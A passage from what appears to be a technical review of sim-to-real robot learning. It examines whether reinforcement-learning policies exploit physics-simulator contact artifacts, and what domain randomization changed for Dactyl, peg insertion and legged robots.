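| Correct only that artifact and rerun the same policy | Most of the reward disappears | The reward barely changes, or falls because the policy is miscalibrated |
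| Continue training in the corrected simulation | The behavior disappears or earns much less | A slightly adjusted version recovers the reward |

The last step matters because a miscalibrated policy can also fail the second. A policy trained with too little friction, for example, may stop moving when the friction is corrected, but a little more training restores its reward.

What to measure depends on the artifact:

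- **Interpenetration depth** is how far two bodies overlap.
- **Energy gained at contact** is the rise in a robot's mechanical energy minus the work its motors did. On a fixed floor, and with any springs counted, it should never be positive. If a 40 kg robot starts from rest and leaves the floor at 2 meters per second, it has 80 joules of kinetic energy. If its motors did only 30 joules of work, the engine supplied at least the other 50.
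- **Foot slip** is how far a foot slides while it carries weight. Real feet slip too, so the telling case is a foot that creeps while the sideways force is below the friction limit.

Penetration depth needs a baseline because soft contacts normally sink in a little under load. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide one in *RoboARC* for physical puzzles that AI coding agents solve by writing robot programs. They replayed 250 solved runs and recorded every contact at every simulator step. The deepest contact in each run had a median of 0.29 millimeters and a maximum of 2.13 across runs, compared with 0.22 and 2.18 in the reference solutions. The agents therefore didn't solve the puzzles by forcing parts unusually deep into each other, although the comparison can't rule out a shortcut that the reference solutions share.

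The engine's contact report may also be wrong. *CRISP* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that MuJoCo's method for finding contacts between certain complex shapes can settle on the wrong points. Computing the overlap separately, using the bodies' shapes and positions, avoids relying on the suspect code.

### Replaying an episode with one correction

The closest published work to the first two steps is an audit of robot benchmarks. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why objects sometimes shot out of their containers just after a robot had put them down. In one episode, a 10-gram can drifting at 0.2 meters per second reached 22 meters per second in a single physics step without the robot touching it. The can gained about 2.4 joules of kinetic energy with no physical source.

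A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection caused the artifact by making the engine register an overlap of about 2 centimeters between bodies that weren't touching. The solver then removed this false overlap in one step, ejecting the object. Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded episodes with the same robot commands but capped the speed at which the engine could push the object out. The cap applied only to the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it.

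LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video along with robot actions, was tested on five tasks that mostly involved putting things into thin-walled containers. In the replay, 21 of 40 failures with an artifact became successes, and 10 of 19 successes with an artifact became failures. Those 10 resemble exploits because the original success depended on the error, as when an ejected can happened to land back in the basket. But these were evaluation runs, and nothing suggests that the model had learned to cause such errors. The replayed commands also couldn't adjust to an object that now lay somewhere else, so some of the 10 might have succeeded if the model had been able to react.

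The audit also shows how such a test can mislead. On the task with the can and the basket, the speed cap turned 18 of 21 failures into successes. Making the can ten times heavier turned 14 into successes, even though the can still reached a median peak speed of 3.72 meters per second. A changed outcome is therefore weak evidence unless the artifact has shrunk. Corrections can also be too broad. When Zhou and colleagues left the cap on for whole episodes, success on one task fell from 90 to 50 percent, because the cap changed physics that the task needed. A better check is to apply the correction to episodes without an artifact, and the brief, targeted cap changed no outcome in 133 of these.

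### IndustReal and the penetrating peg

Tang and colleagues studied the artifact while training a robot in an extension of Isaac Gym built for detailed contact. The robot had to insert round and rectangular pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters of clearance. The team considered some interpenetration unavoidable at the speeds that training requires, and worried that a policy would learn to exploit it. To counter this, their simulation-aware policy update reduces or discards the reward from episodes in which the parts overlap.

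The overlap check works on the shapes themselves:

1. Sample 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. Convert their positions to the socket's frame of reference.
3. Find the closest point on the socket's surface to each one.
4. For every point that lies inside the socket's solid material, compute the depth.
5. Return the largest depth, d.

Tang and colleagues compared four ways of using d in training:

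- **Baseline:** ignore it.
- **Filter only:** discard the episode's return (its total reward) if d exceeds 1 millimeter.
- **Weight only:** multiply the return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε were 1 millimeter, an overlap of half a millimeter would leave 54 percent of the return.
- **Filter and weight:** discard returns above the limit and weight the rest.

They then tested each version in simulation with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. A policy can reach the bottom of the hole by passing through its wall, so they calculated success counting only insertions with an overlap below 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 millimeters, and then with no limit.

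| Training version | Success with overlap under 0.5 mm | Success at any overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 40% at most | 40% at most |
| Filter only | 40% at most | 40% at most |
| Weight only | 40% at most | 40% at most |
| Filter and weight | 84.9–87.6% | 84.9–87.6% |

The range in the last row covers all five ways of counting. The gain is large, but it doesn't look like the result of removing a successful exploit. If the baseline had learned to push pegs through walls, it should have scored well when every insertion counted and badly under the strict limit, but it scored poorly even when penetrating insertions counted. More likely, deep overlaps gave the learning algorithm misleading rewards, and removing those rewards helped it learn to insert the peg at all. Tang and colleagues don't explain why neither the filter nor the weighting helped much alone.

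The policy could still have exploited a different part of the reward. Besides a bonus for success, it earned reward at every step for bringing the peg's shape closer to its final position. A policy might earn more of this alignment reward by pressing the peg into the wall without ever inserting it, and a comparison of success rates wouldn't reveal that. All four versions also used the alignment reward and a curriculum that varied the peg's starting height, so the experiment doesn't show how the overlap rule would perform without them.

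A more direct test would rerun the baseline policy on the insertions where parts overlapped, with the overlap corrected, and count how many still succeed. Tang and colleagues didn't run this test, and they report no hardware trials for the three weaker versions.

On the real robot, the full system picked up parts in 158 of 160 trials, inserted parts placed in its gripper in 100 of 120, and completed the whole sequence of picking, placing and inserting in 107 of 120. Tang and colleagues summarize the results as 83 to 99 percent success over 600 trials. They had randomized the starting positions and added noise to the policy's observations, but left masses, friction and other dynamics fixed because they knew them well. Transfer therefore did not require randomizing the dynamics here. The insertion failures came almost entirely from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole, which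 are real physical effects.

Bronars and colleagues did randomize contact properties and part shapes. Their robot inserted pegs in 173 of 237 real trials, or 73 percent. This lower success rate is weak evidence about the effect of randomization, because their policy had to find the hole by feel, while Tang and colleagues' policy was given the hole's location to within about 2 millimeters along each horizontal axis.

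The 1-millimeter filter is also loose, since it accepts overlaps larger than the gap around the peg. It would be of little use for the parts in *InsertAnything* (2026), where a policy trained entirely in simulation inserted real parts with 0.02 millimeters of clearance, one-fiftieth of the filter's limit.

### Changing the number of contacts

Another assembly experiment comes closer to the pattern expected of an exploit. *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly* (Vuong and Pham, 2023) studies how many contact points a simulation should keep when two complicated shapes touch. Each contact acts like a spring. N contacts of stiffness K pushing in the same direction have a total stiffness of NK, so dividing a surface into more pieces makes it stiffer.

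They demonstrated the problem in MuJoCo with a box on a slope. The box was divided so finely that it could generate 512 contacts, and the excess force produced so much friction that it stuck, while a real box slid. Their method first groups nearby contacts into a fixed number of clusters, then scales down the stiffnesses to keep the total stiffness below a limit. With the scaling, the simulated box slid as theory predicted.

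Vuong and Pham then trained policies to insert a double pin with 0.2 millimeters of clearance. They took three that had reached 100 percent success in simulation and ran each one 20 times on a real robot.

| Contacts kept in training | Real success | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 clusters | 0% | none completed |
| 4 clusters | 100% | 3.63 seconds |
| 10 clusters with scaled stiffness | 95% | 2.87 seconds |

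The policy trained with two clusters could start the insertion but never finish it. Changing only the contact model in training turned complete failure into near-complete success. This is stronger evidence that the simulated contact caused the failure than a poor hardware result alone would be.

Vuong and Pham's result still doesn't establish an exploit. They explain that the pin usually touches the hole at four points, so simulating only two contact clusters gave inaccurate force readings, and the policy learned to respond to forces that the real sensor doesn't produce. That would be an ordinary modelling error. Alternatively, two contacts may have let the simulated pin rotate into positions that a real hole blocks, and the policy's reward would then have depended on the error. Running the two-cluster policy unchanged in the four-cluster simulation, while measuring the pin's overlap with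 the hole, would help to decide between these explanations.

When no exploit was apparent, the contact model still changed what the policies learned. With ten clusters, the robot tilted the pin to find the hole, while with four it mostly slid the pin around, apparently at random. Sliding took longer but worked every time.

### Measurements during training since 2025

Recent papers acknowledge the problem more often than they measure it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that reinforcement learning can favor policies that exploit interpenetration, spurious impulses, or contacts that stick when they should slide. It adds that the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which of these a policy can find.

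*ConCent* (2026), which trains robot arms from a single demonstration, penalizes certain unnecessary contacts and ends a training episode early if bodies overlap severely. Ending the episode prevents any further reward from the overlap but doesn't show whether the overlap would have produced any.

For robot hands, Abuelsamen found no reward term for interpenetration in any of 21 methods for turning an object in the grasp. Among eight methods that train a hand to copy recorded human motion, those that dealt with overlap handled it in the reference motion, before the policy ran. One of them, TopoRetarget, limits overlap in that motion but doesn't measure it again in the trained policy's behavior. Nvidia's published assembly code already computes the depth of overlap and reduces the reward as that depth approaches a millimeter, so the omission isn't due to a lack of tools.

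None of these studies tracks overlap or contact energy through a training run and then corrects the artifact to see whether the reward persists. The extra computation may be part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues' monitor added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds to each physics step in one PhysX-based simulator, which is a large delay over billions of training steps. In Isaac Sim, however, it increased an episode's running time by only 3 to 7 percent, and an engineer could reduce the overhead further by monitoring a small sample of the parallel simulations.

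## What did randomization change for OpenAI's Dactyl hand and other manipulators?

Much of domain randomization's reputation comes from Dactyl, OpenAI's system for turning a block with a robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained Dactyl's policy entirely in simulation and ran it on the real hand. They also trained policies with groups of randomizations left out, so their results show how much each group contributed to transfer.

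### The hand and its simulations

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 joints. Twenty motors in its base move the joints by pulling on tendons. The block starts on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation before getting a new target. A trial on the robot ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets in a row. The score is the number of targets reached.

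OpenAI trained Dactyl in MuJoCo. The team fitted 264 parameters of the simulated hand to recordings of the real one, but still considered the result a rough approximation. The simulated motors turned the joints directly, without tendons, and the simulated fingertips were rigid. MuJoCo's softened contacts let rigid shapes overlap slightly, but they don't reproduce the way a rubber fingertip flattens against a block.

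The team therefore drew new physical properties at the start of every training episode:

| Property | Random variation |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Motor strength (force gain) | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Joint limits | shifted, with a standard deviation of 0.15 radians |
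| Gravity along each axis | shifted, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² |

They also added effects that the basic simulation lacked:

- **Backlash:** slack in the tendons, which delays a joint when its motor reverses. The amount varied around calibrated values.
- **Delay:** in each episode, every motor had a 50 percent chance of receiving its commands 80 milliseconds late.
- **Random forces:** at each control step, the block had a chance of being pushed. That chance ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent, depending on the episode.
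- **Faulty signals:** motor commands contained noise, and the motion-capture system sometimes lost track of a fingertip.

The contact model stayed the same throughout. The randomization closest to a solver change lengthened the physics time step by a random amount, averaging 1 to 10 percent. Any contact artifact that helped the policy would therefore have been present in essentially every training episode.

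### Leaving randomizations out

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They trained five policies and gave each ten trials on the same robot, alternating between policies so that any change in the hand's condition would affect all five.

| Training simulation | Median | Mean | Targets reached in each trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
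| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Each row is one policy and ten trials, and scores vary widely within a row, so small differences mean little. Pairing every trial in one row with every trial in another gives 100 comparisons. The fully randomized policy scores higher in 93 of them against the unrandomized policy, 84 against the one trained without added effects, and 81 against the one trained without physics randomization. It scores higher in only 52 against the policy trained without observation noise, barely better than chance. The team thinks this is because their motion-capture system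 has very little noise. When cameras tracked the block instead, leaving observation noise out of training lowered the median score from 11.5 to 3.5.

A policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task without randomization, and about 100 years to reach the same performance in the fully randomized simulation.

The ablation shows that randomization improved transfer, but it doesn't identify any exploit that randomization removed. The paper and its appendices don't describe how the unrandomized policies turned the block in simulation, and they report no interpenetration measurements or reruns with a contact error corrected.

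The failures may have come from a lack of practice with backlash and delay, which the real hand has, rather than from exploits. The policy trained without added effects had practiced with varied masses, friction and damping, yet its median was only 2. Its simulation had no backlash or delay, and neither did the simulation for the policy trained with no randomization. However, the added effects also included random forces, which can disrupt some exploits, so this result doesn't rule out an exploit.

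### Failures that remained

Even the fully randomized policy did much worse on the robot than in simulation, where its median was 50. For an eight-sided prism, the median fell from 30 in simulation to 5 on the robot.

The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained another policy with that joint locked, and its median on the robot was 28.5. Locking the wrist did not change the median in simulation. The wrist joint also broke most often, probably because it carried the most weight, so a mismatch between the simulated and real joint is a plausible cause of the drops. The simulated grip might also have depended on a contact error during that movement, but the experiment didn't test this.

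Other failures involved features that the simulation lacked or never varied. The block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that wasn't in the model. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. The team suggests this was because they hadn't randomized any of MuJoCo's rolling parameters, or because rolling objects are more sensitive to details such as screw holes.

Dactyl's policy appears to use its memory for implicit system identification. After five seconds of handling the block, the network's internal state can be used to predict correctly whether the block is larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases. Two policies without memory had medians of 3 and 3.5 on the robot, and often got stuck until time ran out. The team ran these trials at different times, so the comparison is less reliable than the ablation. As described earlier, memory can also let a policy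 identify its simulator and keep an exploit for the simulators where it works.

### Pushing a puck across a table

In a simpler experiment, described in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a seven-jointed robot arm in MuJoCo to push a puck to within 7 centimeters of a target. They did little calibration and instead randomized 95 parameters over wide ranges. The masses of the arm's parts varied from a quarter to four times their defaults, and the puck's friction coefficient varied from 0.1 to 5.

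| Change to the training simulation | Success on the robot | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (full randomization) | 89% | 28 |
| Fixed masses for the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Fixed puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| No observation noise | 25% | 12 |

All five of these policies had memory. Among policies without memory, one trained with no randomization failed in all 10 trials, while one trained with full randomization succeeded in 8 of 12.

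Performance fell most when training left out sensor noise or variable timing, which stood in for delays in the robot's controller. Neither is an error in simulated contact. A policy trained with both could still do the task, so the others lacked practice with delay and noise, as one would expect from an ordinary modelling error. Peng and colleagues mention exploitation of simulator quirks as a reason to randomize, but they don't identify any such exploitation in their own policies.

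Their policy sometimes pressed on one side of the puck to tip it partly up before sliding it to the target. This worked on the real table, so a behavior that looks like an exploit isn't necessarily one.

Observation noise mattered much more for the arm than for Dactyl with motion capture, although both projects used the same tracking system. This may be because the arm's policy received velocities as well as positions, while Dactyl's received only positions. Estimating velocity from successive positions magnifies small errors.

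### Ranges that widen automatically

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the 2018 block policy on OpenAI's updated hand, which had larger rubber areas on the fingertips and other changes. The median number of consecutive successes fell from 13 to 2, even though the policy, including any exploit it contained, was the same. The team attributes the drop to changes in the setup since 2018. Leaving out all physics randomization in the earlier ablation caused an equally large drop.

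Keeping hand-tuned ranges up to date with changing hardware takes a lot of work. Akkaya and colleagues replaced them with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single simulation, calibrated to the real hand.
2. Set one parameter to the top or bottom of its current range, draw the others from within theirs, and record how many targets the policy reaches.
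3. After 240 results for that boundary, take the average. If it is at least 20, widen the range there. If it is 10 or less, narrow it.
4. Repeat for all boundaries throughout training.

They compared the resulting policies on the block task, again with ten robot trials each:

| Training | Median in simulation | Median on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual ranges, 13.8 days | 50 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, 0.6 days | 15 | 0.5 |
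| Automatic ranges, 4.4 days | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 50 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 50 | 42 |

The two policies trained for 13.8 days differed only in their ranges, so comparing them is fair. The longest run also used more computing power, which may explain part of its lead. Policies with the same median in simulation ranged from 1 to 42 on the robot, so a high score under one set of randomized parameters is weak evidence of transfer.

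The widening rule can eliminate an exploit or leave it in place. Suppose a behavior exploits an artifact that disappears when some parameter is high. As the range grows toward high values, the policy's score at the boundary falls, and the range stops growing. The policy may then find a behavior that also works at the boundary. If it doesn't, training continues to exclude the simulations where the exploit would fail.

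For the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues went further than the 2018 randomization by also varying some settings of the contact model, including the softness of contacts and the friction that resists rolling and spinning. Varying the softness changes how strongly overlapping bodies push apart, but every simulation still uses MuJoCo's soft contacts. The team didn't test the contact randomization separately, so its contribution is unknown.

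OpenAI's model of the Rubik's Cube consisted of 26 rigid pieces held together by joints and contact forces. A real cube is slightly elastic, which lets a face turn when its neighbors aren't perfectly aligned. The team tried adding springs to reproduce this, but found that MuJoCo's soft contacts already behaved similarly. Turning a simulated face may therefore involve overlap between the pieces without being an exploit, because the plastic of a real cube also deforms slightly.

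Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the simulated hand and cube with small neural networks to cover effects they couldn't model. Each network had random weights that stayed fixed for a whole episode. In tests on other simulations, this worked better than training an opponent to disrupt the policy, which the team attributes to the random networks producing more diverse disturbances.

The best policy completed a full scramble of 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube) in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half of it in 6. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard as solving a scrambled one, so OpenAI announced these results as success rates of 20 percent on the hardest scrambles and 60 percent on those that need 15 face turns. The cube in these trials had sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the hand relied on cameras to determine those angles, it completed half the scramble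 in 2 of 10 trials and never completed all of it.

Some of the improvement also came from modelling the robot more accurately, as with IndustReal's peg insertion. On a simplified cube, adding simulated tendons to the fingers and recalibrating the hand raised the median number of face turns over ten robot trials from 5 to 15.5.

The cube policy also showed signs of adapting during a trial. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down again and then recovered. In the block task, training on wider randomization ranges made the block's size easier to predict from the network's state, raising accuracy from 68 to 83 percent.

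### Predicting transfer from recorded data

Wider randomization ranges don't always improve transfer, and testing every policy on the robot is slow. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) proposed a check that needs no new robot trials. They trained a second network in the same randomized simulations to predict how the hand and object would move next, then tested it on about 500 recordings from real hands. They expected a policy to transfer less well the larger the network's prediction errors were on these recordings.

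In one training run, they compared three versions of a block policy, with 20 robot trials for each. The prediction error fell from 80.7 to 61.6 between the first two versions, then barely changed, reaching 59.4. Average scores on the robot also improved most between the first two, rising from 1.55 to 3.35 targets and then to 3.95, although the randomization ranges kept widening. In another run, the error correctly indicated a decline in the average score from 3.15 to 2.55, a difference small enough to be chance.

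The measure is coarse. Among five older policies trained with the same algorithm, the one with the lowest error averaged 17.3 targets, while another with a slightly higher error averaged 30.7. But the measure did reflect larger differences in training. Policies averaged 2.5 targets when trained with fixed calibrated parameters, 5.6 with fixed randomization ranges and 25.0 with automatic ones. All three groups trained with custom effects such as backlash and delay, so even the first had some randomization.

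Zhang and colleagues also ran one Rubik's Cube policy in eight setups, using three hands, two tracking systems and varying amounts of wear. Its average score ranged from 4.3 to 20.3, and ranking the setups by prediction error gave the correct order. The method therefore detects a mismatch between simulated and real motion, whether it comes from the simulator or a worn hand. It can't show whether the policy benefited from the mismatch.

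### In-hand manipulation since Dactyl

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) later reproduced the block task with a much cheaper hand, the four-fingered Allegro, and trained in Isaac Gym, whose contact model differs from MuJoCo's. Automatic randomization widened the range of the multiplier on the object's friction from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60. The camera-based policies outperformed OpenAI's, though the hands were too different for a direct comparison. The success of randomization with hands therefore doesn't depend on MuJoCo in particular. But each policy trained with only one contact model, so neither project tested whether a policy depended on that model's errors.

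Explicit adaptation can improve on randomization alone. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, trained a policy to spin objects on the fingertips of an Allegro Hand. A separate network continuously estimated a summary of the object's properties from recent joint positions and commands. The policy turned heavy real objects by an average of 23.96 radians (almost four full turns) in trials of up to 30 seconds. A policy trained with randomization but without the estimator averaged 9.67 radians and moved more cautiously, as one would expect of a policy that has to use much the same behavior for every object.

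By 2026, training with randomized simulations had become routine. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) runs 16,384 simulations in parallel on one graphics processor, varies friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, and gradually introduces random forces and frozen motor commands. One of the training setups in *AnyViewDex* (2026) still widens the variation automatically, over 50 levels of difficulty.

Several recent projects measure the robot first and randomize only what remains uncertain. For *WM-Craftnet* (2026), engineers matched the simulated finger joints to the real ones with an average error below 0.2 degrees, then varied friction and motor gains to cover the remaining mismatch. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses random delays and joint offsets for the same purpose. The randomization ranges can then be much narrower. In *Beyond Binary*, the peg's static friction coefficient varies from 0.2 to 0.4, compared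 with 0.1 to 5 for Peng and colleagues' puck.

Motor delays are still a major obstacle. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) found that freezing the commands to three randomly chosen joints, for up to ten steps at a time, helped transfer more than anything else tested. The freezes imitate motor lag, backlash and missed commands, which were the main causes of failure on the real hand. This agrees with the earlier ablations, in which delay and similar effects mattered at least as much as masses and friction.

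Rotating objects also remains difficult. In *DexMani*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) count a trial as successful if a cap, object or faucet handle makes one full turn. Their method's average success rate was 57.5 percent across three such tasks with one robot hand, and 43.4 percent across three other hands unscrewing caps.

The training code for *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a tendon-driven hand, drew random values for the cube's mass and friction but mistakenly overwrote them before they took effect, so every policy trained with a 69.2-gram cube and a friction coefficient of 0.3. The team noticed and reported the values as fixed. The learned controller still transferred to the real hand unchanged, after small adjustments to the cable scaling and resting pose. Fingertip friction did vary, so the grip between finger and cube probably varied too. But the cube's mass stayed fixed, which suggests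 that randomizing mass isn't always necessary, at least for a known object.

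## Do walking robots need randomized physics to transfer?

Only some walking robots need randomized physics to transfer. Several four-legged robots have walked in the real world with policies trained on fixed masses and motor properties, while the two-legged robot Cassie usually fell without randomized training. Where randomization was unnecessary, engineers had modelled the motors accurately or chosen a controller that tolerates errors in the simulation. A successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that randomization removed a simulator exploit.

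### Minitaur: better motors first

In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to gallop and trot. They used the Bullet physics engine, with a reward for distance covered and a penalty for energy use. In the unmodified simulator, training produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately.

Tan and colleagues blamed two errors, neither involving contact. Bullet's built-in motor controller calculates the torque that will meet its target at the end of the time step, so simulated motors stay stable even at very stiff settings. A real controller can react only to the position it has just measured, so it may oscillate at the same settings. They replaced Bullet's controller with a model of an electric motor. At first they assumed that torque rises in proportion to current, and the real robot often sank or couldn't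 lift its feet. They then changed the model so that torque levels off at high currents.

The other error was in timing. In Bullet, the policy received sensor readings instantly, but on the robot they typically arrived 15 to 19 milliseconds late. The team added this delay to the simulation.

With both corrections, a gallop emerged without anyone specifying it. It reached 1.34 meters per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. A trot, which the team guided with a rhythmic leg pattern, reached 0.50 in simulation and 0.60 on the robot.

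To find out what mattered, the team trained 100 trotting controllers in each version of the simulation. They took the three with the highest simulated reward and ran each one three times on the robot.

| Training simulation | Reward in simulation | Reward on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | High | Low |
| Original, with random pushes | High | Low |
| Improved motors and delay, with random pushes | High | Close to simulation |

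Even with random pushes, controllers failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either the corrected motor model or the delay. Tan and colleagues plot the rewards but do not give the numbers, so the size of each effect is approximate.

Randomization helped once the team had improved the simulator. They varied mass by 20 percent, inertia by 50 percent, delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds and ground friction from 0.5 to 1.25. They left Bullet's other contact settings at their defaults, so this randomization couldn't have removed an exploit that depended on those settings.

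The policy's inputs also affected transfer. Policies that received 12 measurements, including the motor angles, scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot than policies that received only four measurements of body tilt and rotation. Tan and colleagues think that with more inputs, the real robot is more likely to encounter combinations that never occurred in training. Policies with four inputs and randomization did best, and in all nine of their runs the robot covered more than 3 meters and stayed upright for the full six seconds.

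The slow walk worked only in simulation, but it probably wasn't fully an exploit. Its balance may have depended on unrealistically stable motors, yet Tan and colleagues suspect that the same motor model also held the robot back, and correcting it led to a faster gait. They don't report running the slow walk unchanged in the corrected simulator, which would have shown how much it relied on the error.

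### Laikago: transfer without randomized dynamics

Two years later, Xie, Da and colleagues trained a larger four-legged robot, Laikago, in Isaac Gym without randomizing its dynamics (*Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, 2020). The real robot walked, trotted and paced (moved both legs on one side together) with no further training. This was surprising because Peng, Coumans and colleagues had found that direct transfer failed for similar gaits on the same type of robot.

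Xie and colleagues made three choices that help explain their success:

- **Reference motions.** The reward favored following a rough, hand-designed pattern of leg movements, and the policy only adjusted that pattern. A gait that gained speed from a contact error would have scored poorly if it departed far from the pattern.
- **Velocity feedback.** The policy received an estimate of how fast the body was moving, including sideways.
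- **Soft joints.** Each joint's torque was 40 newton-meters for every radian between its target angle and its actual angle, minus some damping. Peng, Coumans and colleagues had used 220.

Errors in contact timing matter less when the joints are soft, because the policy then in effect controls how hard the legs push rather than exactly where they go. If a foot lands early and leaves a joint 0.1 radians from where the policy expected it, the torque is off by 4 newton-meters for a soft joint with a gain of 40, but by 16 for a stiffer one with a gain of 160.

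Xie and colleagues tested how much disturbance the policies could take without falling within ten seconds. The simulated figures are averages over three policies per gait, while the real-robot figures come from one.

| Test | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest joint gain (N·m/rad) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
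| Longest delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Steepest climb | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Steepest descent | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The real system's delay was under 4 milliseconds, far less than the policies could tolerate, even though they were not trained with delays. But the simulation sometimes overestimated the robot's limits. The pacing robot carried less than half the predicted load, and both gaits failed on much gentler climbs than predicted.

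The team then reversed two of the choices. Pacing policies without velocity feedback couldn't control sideways drift and often fell over. Trotting policies with a gain of 160 moved stiffly, and the robot sometimes kicked a foot backward before it had landed. Neither version transferred, with or without randomized mass, inertia, joint gain and delay. Training the pacing policies with sideways pushes didn't help either.

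In this setting, randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient. Xie and colleagues limit the claim to their robot and gaits, and they expect a larger gap for running, jumping and galloping. They also note that Minitaur needed randomized delay and that ANYmal, another four-legged robot, needed a better motor model. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Minitaur galloped.

### Cassie and the case for randomization

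Reference motions aren't always enough for a walking policy to transfer. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) rewarded policies for following a recorded walk, then tested them on the robot Cassie for up to 40 seconds. All ten policies with memory trained with randomization walked for the full 40 seconds, compared with two of ten trained without it. Of the ten memoryless policies trained without randomization, one succeeded.

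Without randomization, the policies with memory earned much more reward in simulation than the memoryless ones but lasted about as long on the robot, averaging 11.7 seconds against 12.3. Siekmann and colleagues conclude that memory let them overfit the simulated physics. An exploit would produce this pattern, but sensitivity to ordinary physical parameters could explain the falls on hardware more simply. In another test, the team ran the policies in simulation under ten random settings of mass, damping and center of mass. Policies with memory trained without randomization fell within two seconds under four of the settings, although the contact model hadn't changed.

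The team also suspected that the simulated center of mass was wrong, so they varied the pelvis's center of mass across a 31-centimeter range from front to back. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022), another legged robot moved shakily after training without randomization, and the researchers blamed small errors in leg length, motor position and center of mass. In both cases, randomization probably compensated for inaccurate measurements of the robot's body.

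Measuring the robot can partly replace randomizing its physics. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, adjusted a simulated motor until its movements matched recordings of a real one. Over ten runs on a real robot, a policy trained with the fitted model traveled 46 percent farther on average than one trained with the default model and turned off course 75 percent less.

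Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, fitted whole robots. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Hang the robot in the air and swing all its joints at gradually rising frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds.
2. Replay the same commands in 4,096 simulations with different parameters.
3. Search for the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, that best reproduce the recorded motion. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such parameters.
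4. Train the walking policy with those values fixed.

Policies trained this way transferred to three four-legged robots, and the team also used the fitting method on ten others. ANYmal used 32 percent less energy per unit of weight and distance than it did with the team's earlier method.

The feet never touch the ground during this fitting, so it can't correct contact errors. The walking policies still worked on real floors after training with a single contact model, so any contact errors did not stop these gaits from transferring. However, Bjelonic and colleagues did randomize pushes, ground friction and terrain. They also penalized fast foot landings to protect the gears, and this penalty would also discourage an unanticipated exploit like the stamping gait Boeing described.

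Given these cases, any successful transfer could come from accurate motors, useful feedback, soft joints, a reference motion, a penalty on hard landings, or randomization. Showing that randomization was responsible requires a comparison in which only randomization changes, as in the Cassie experiment. To show that it also removed an exploit, we would need evidence that the policy trained without randomization had one.

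### A floor that acted as a trampoline

The clearest simulator exploit in this group of studies came from the contact model, and the researchers removed it by changing that model. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. They used a differentiable simulator, which computes how a small change in each action would change the reward. Training can then follow these derivatives instead of estimating the best direction from many random trials. The derivatives are useful only if forces change smoothly, but contact forces appear abruptly when a foot touches the floor.

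The team compared three kinds of contact:

| Contact model | Gait learned | When run with hard contact |
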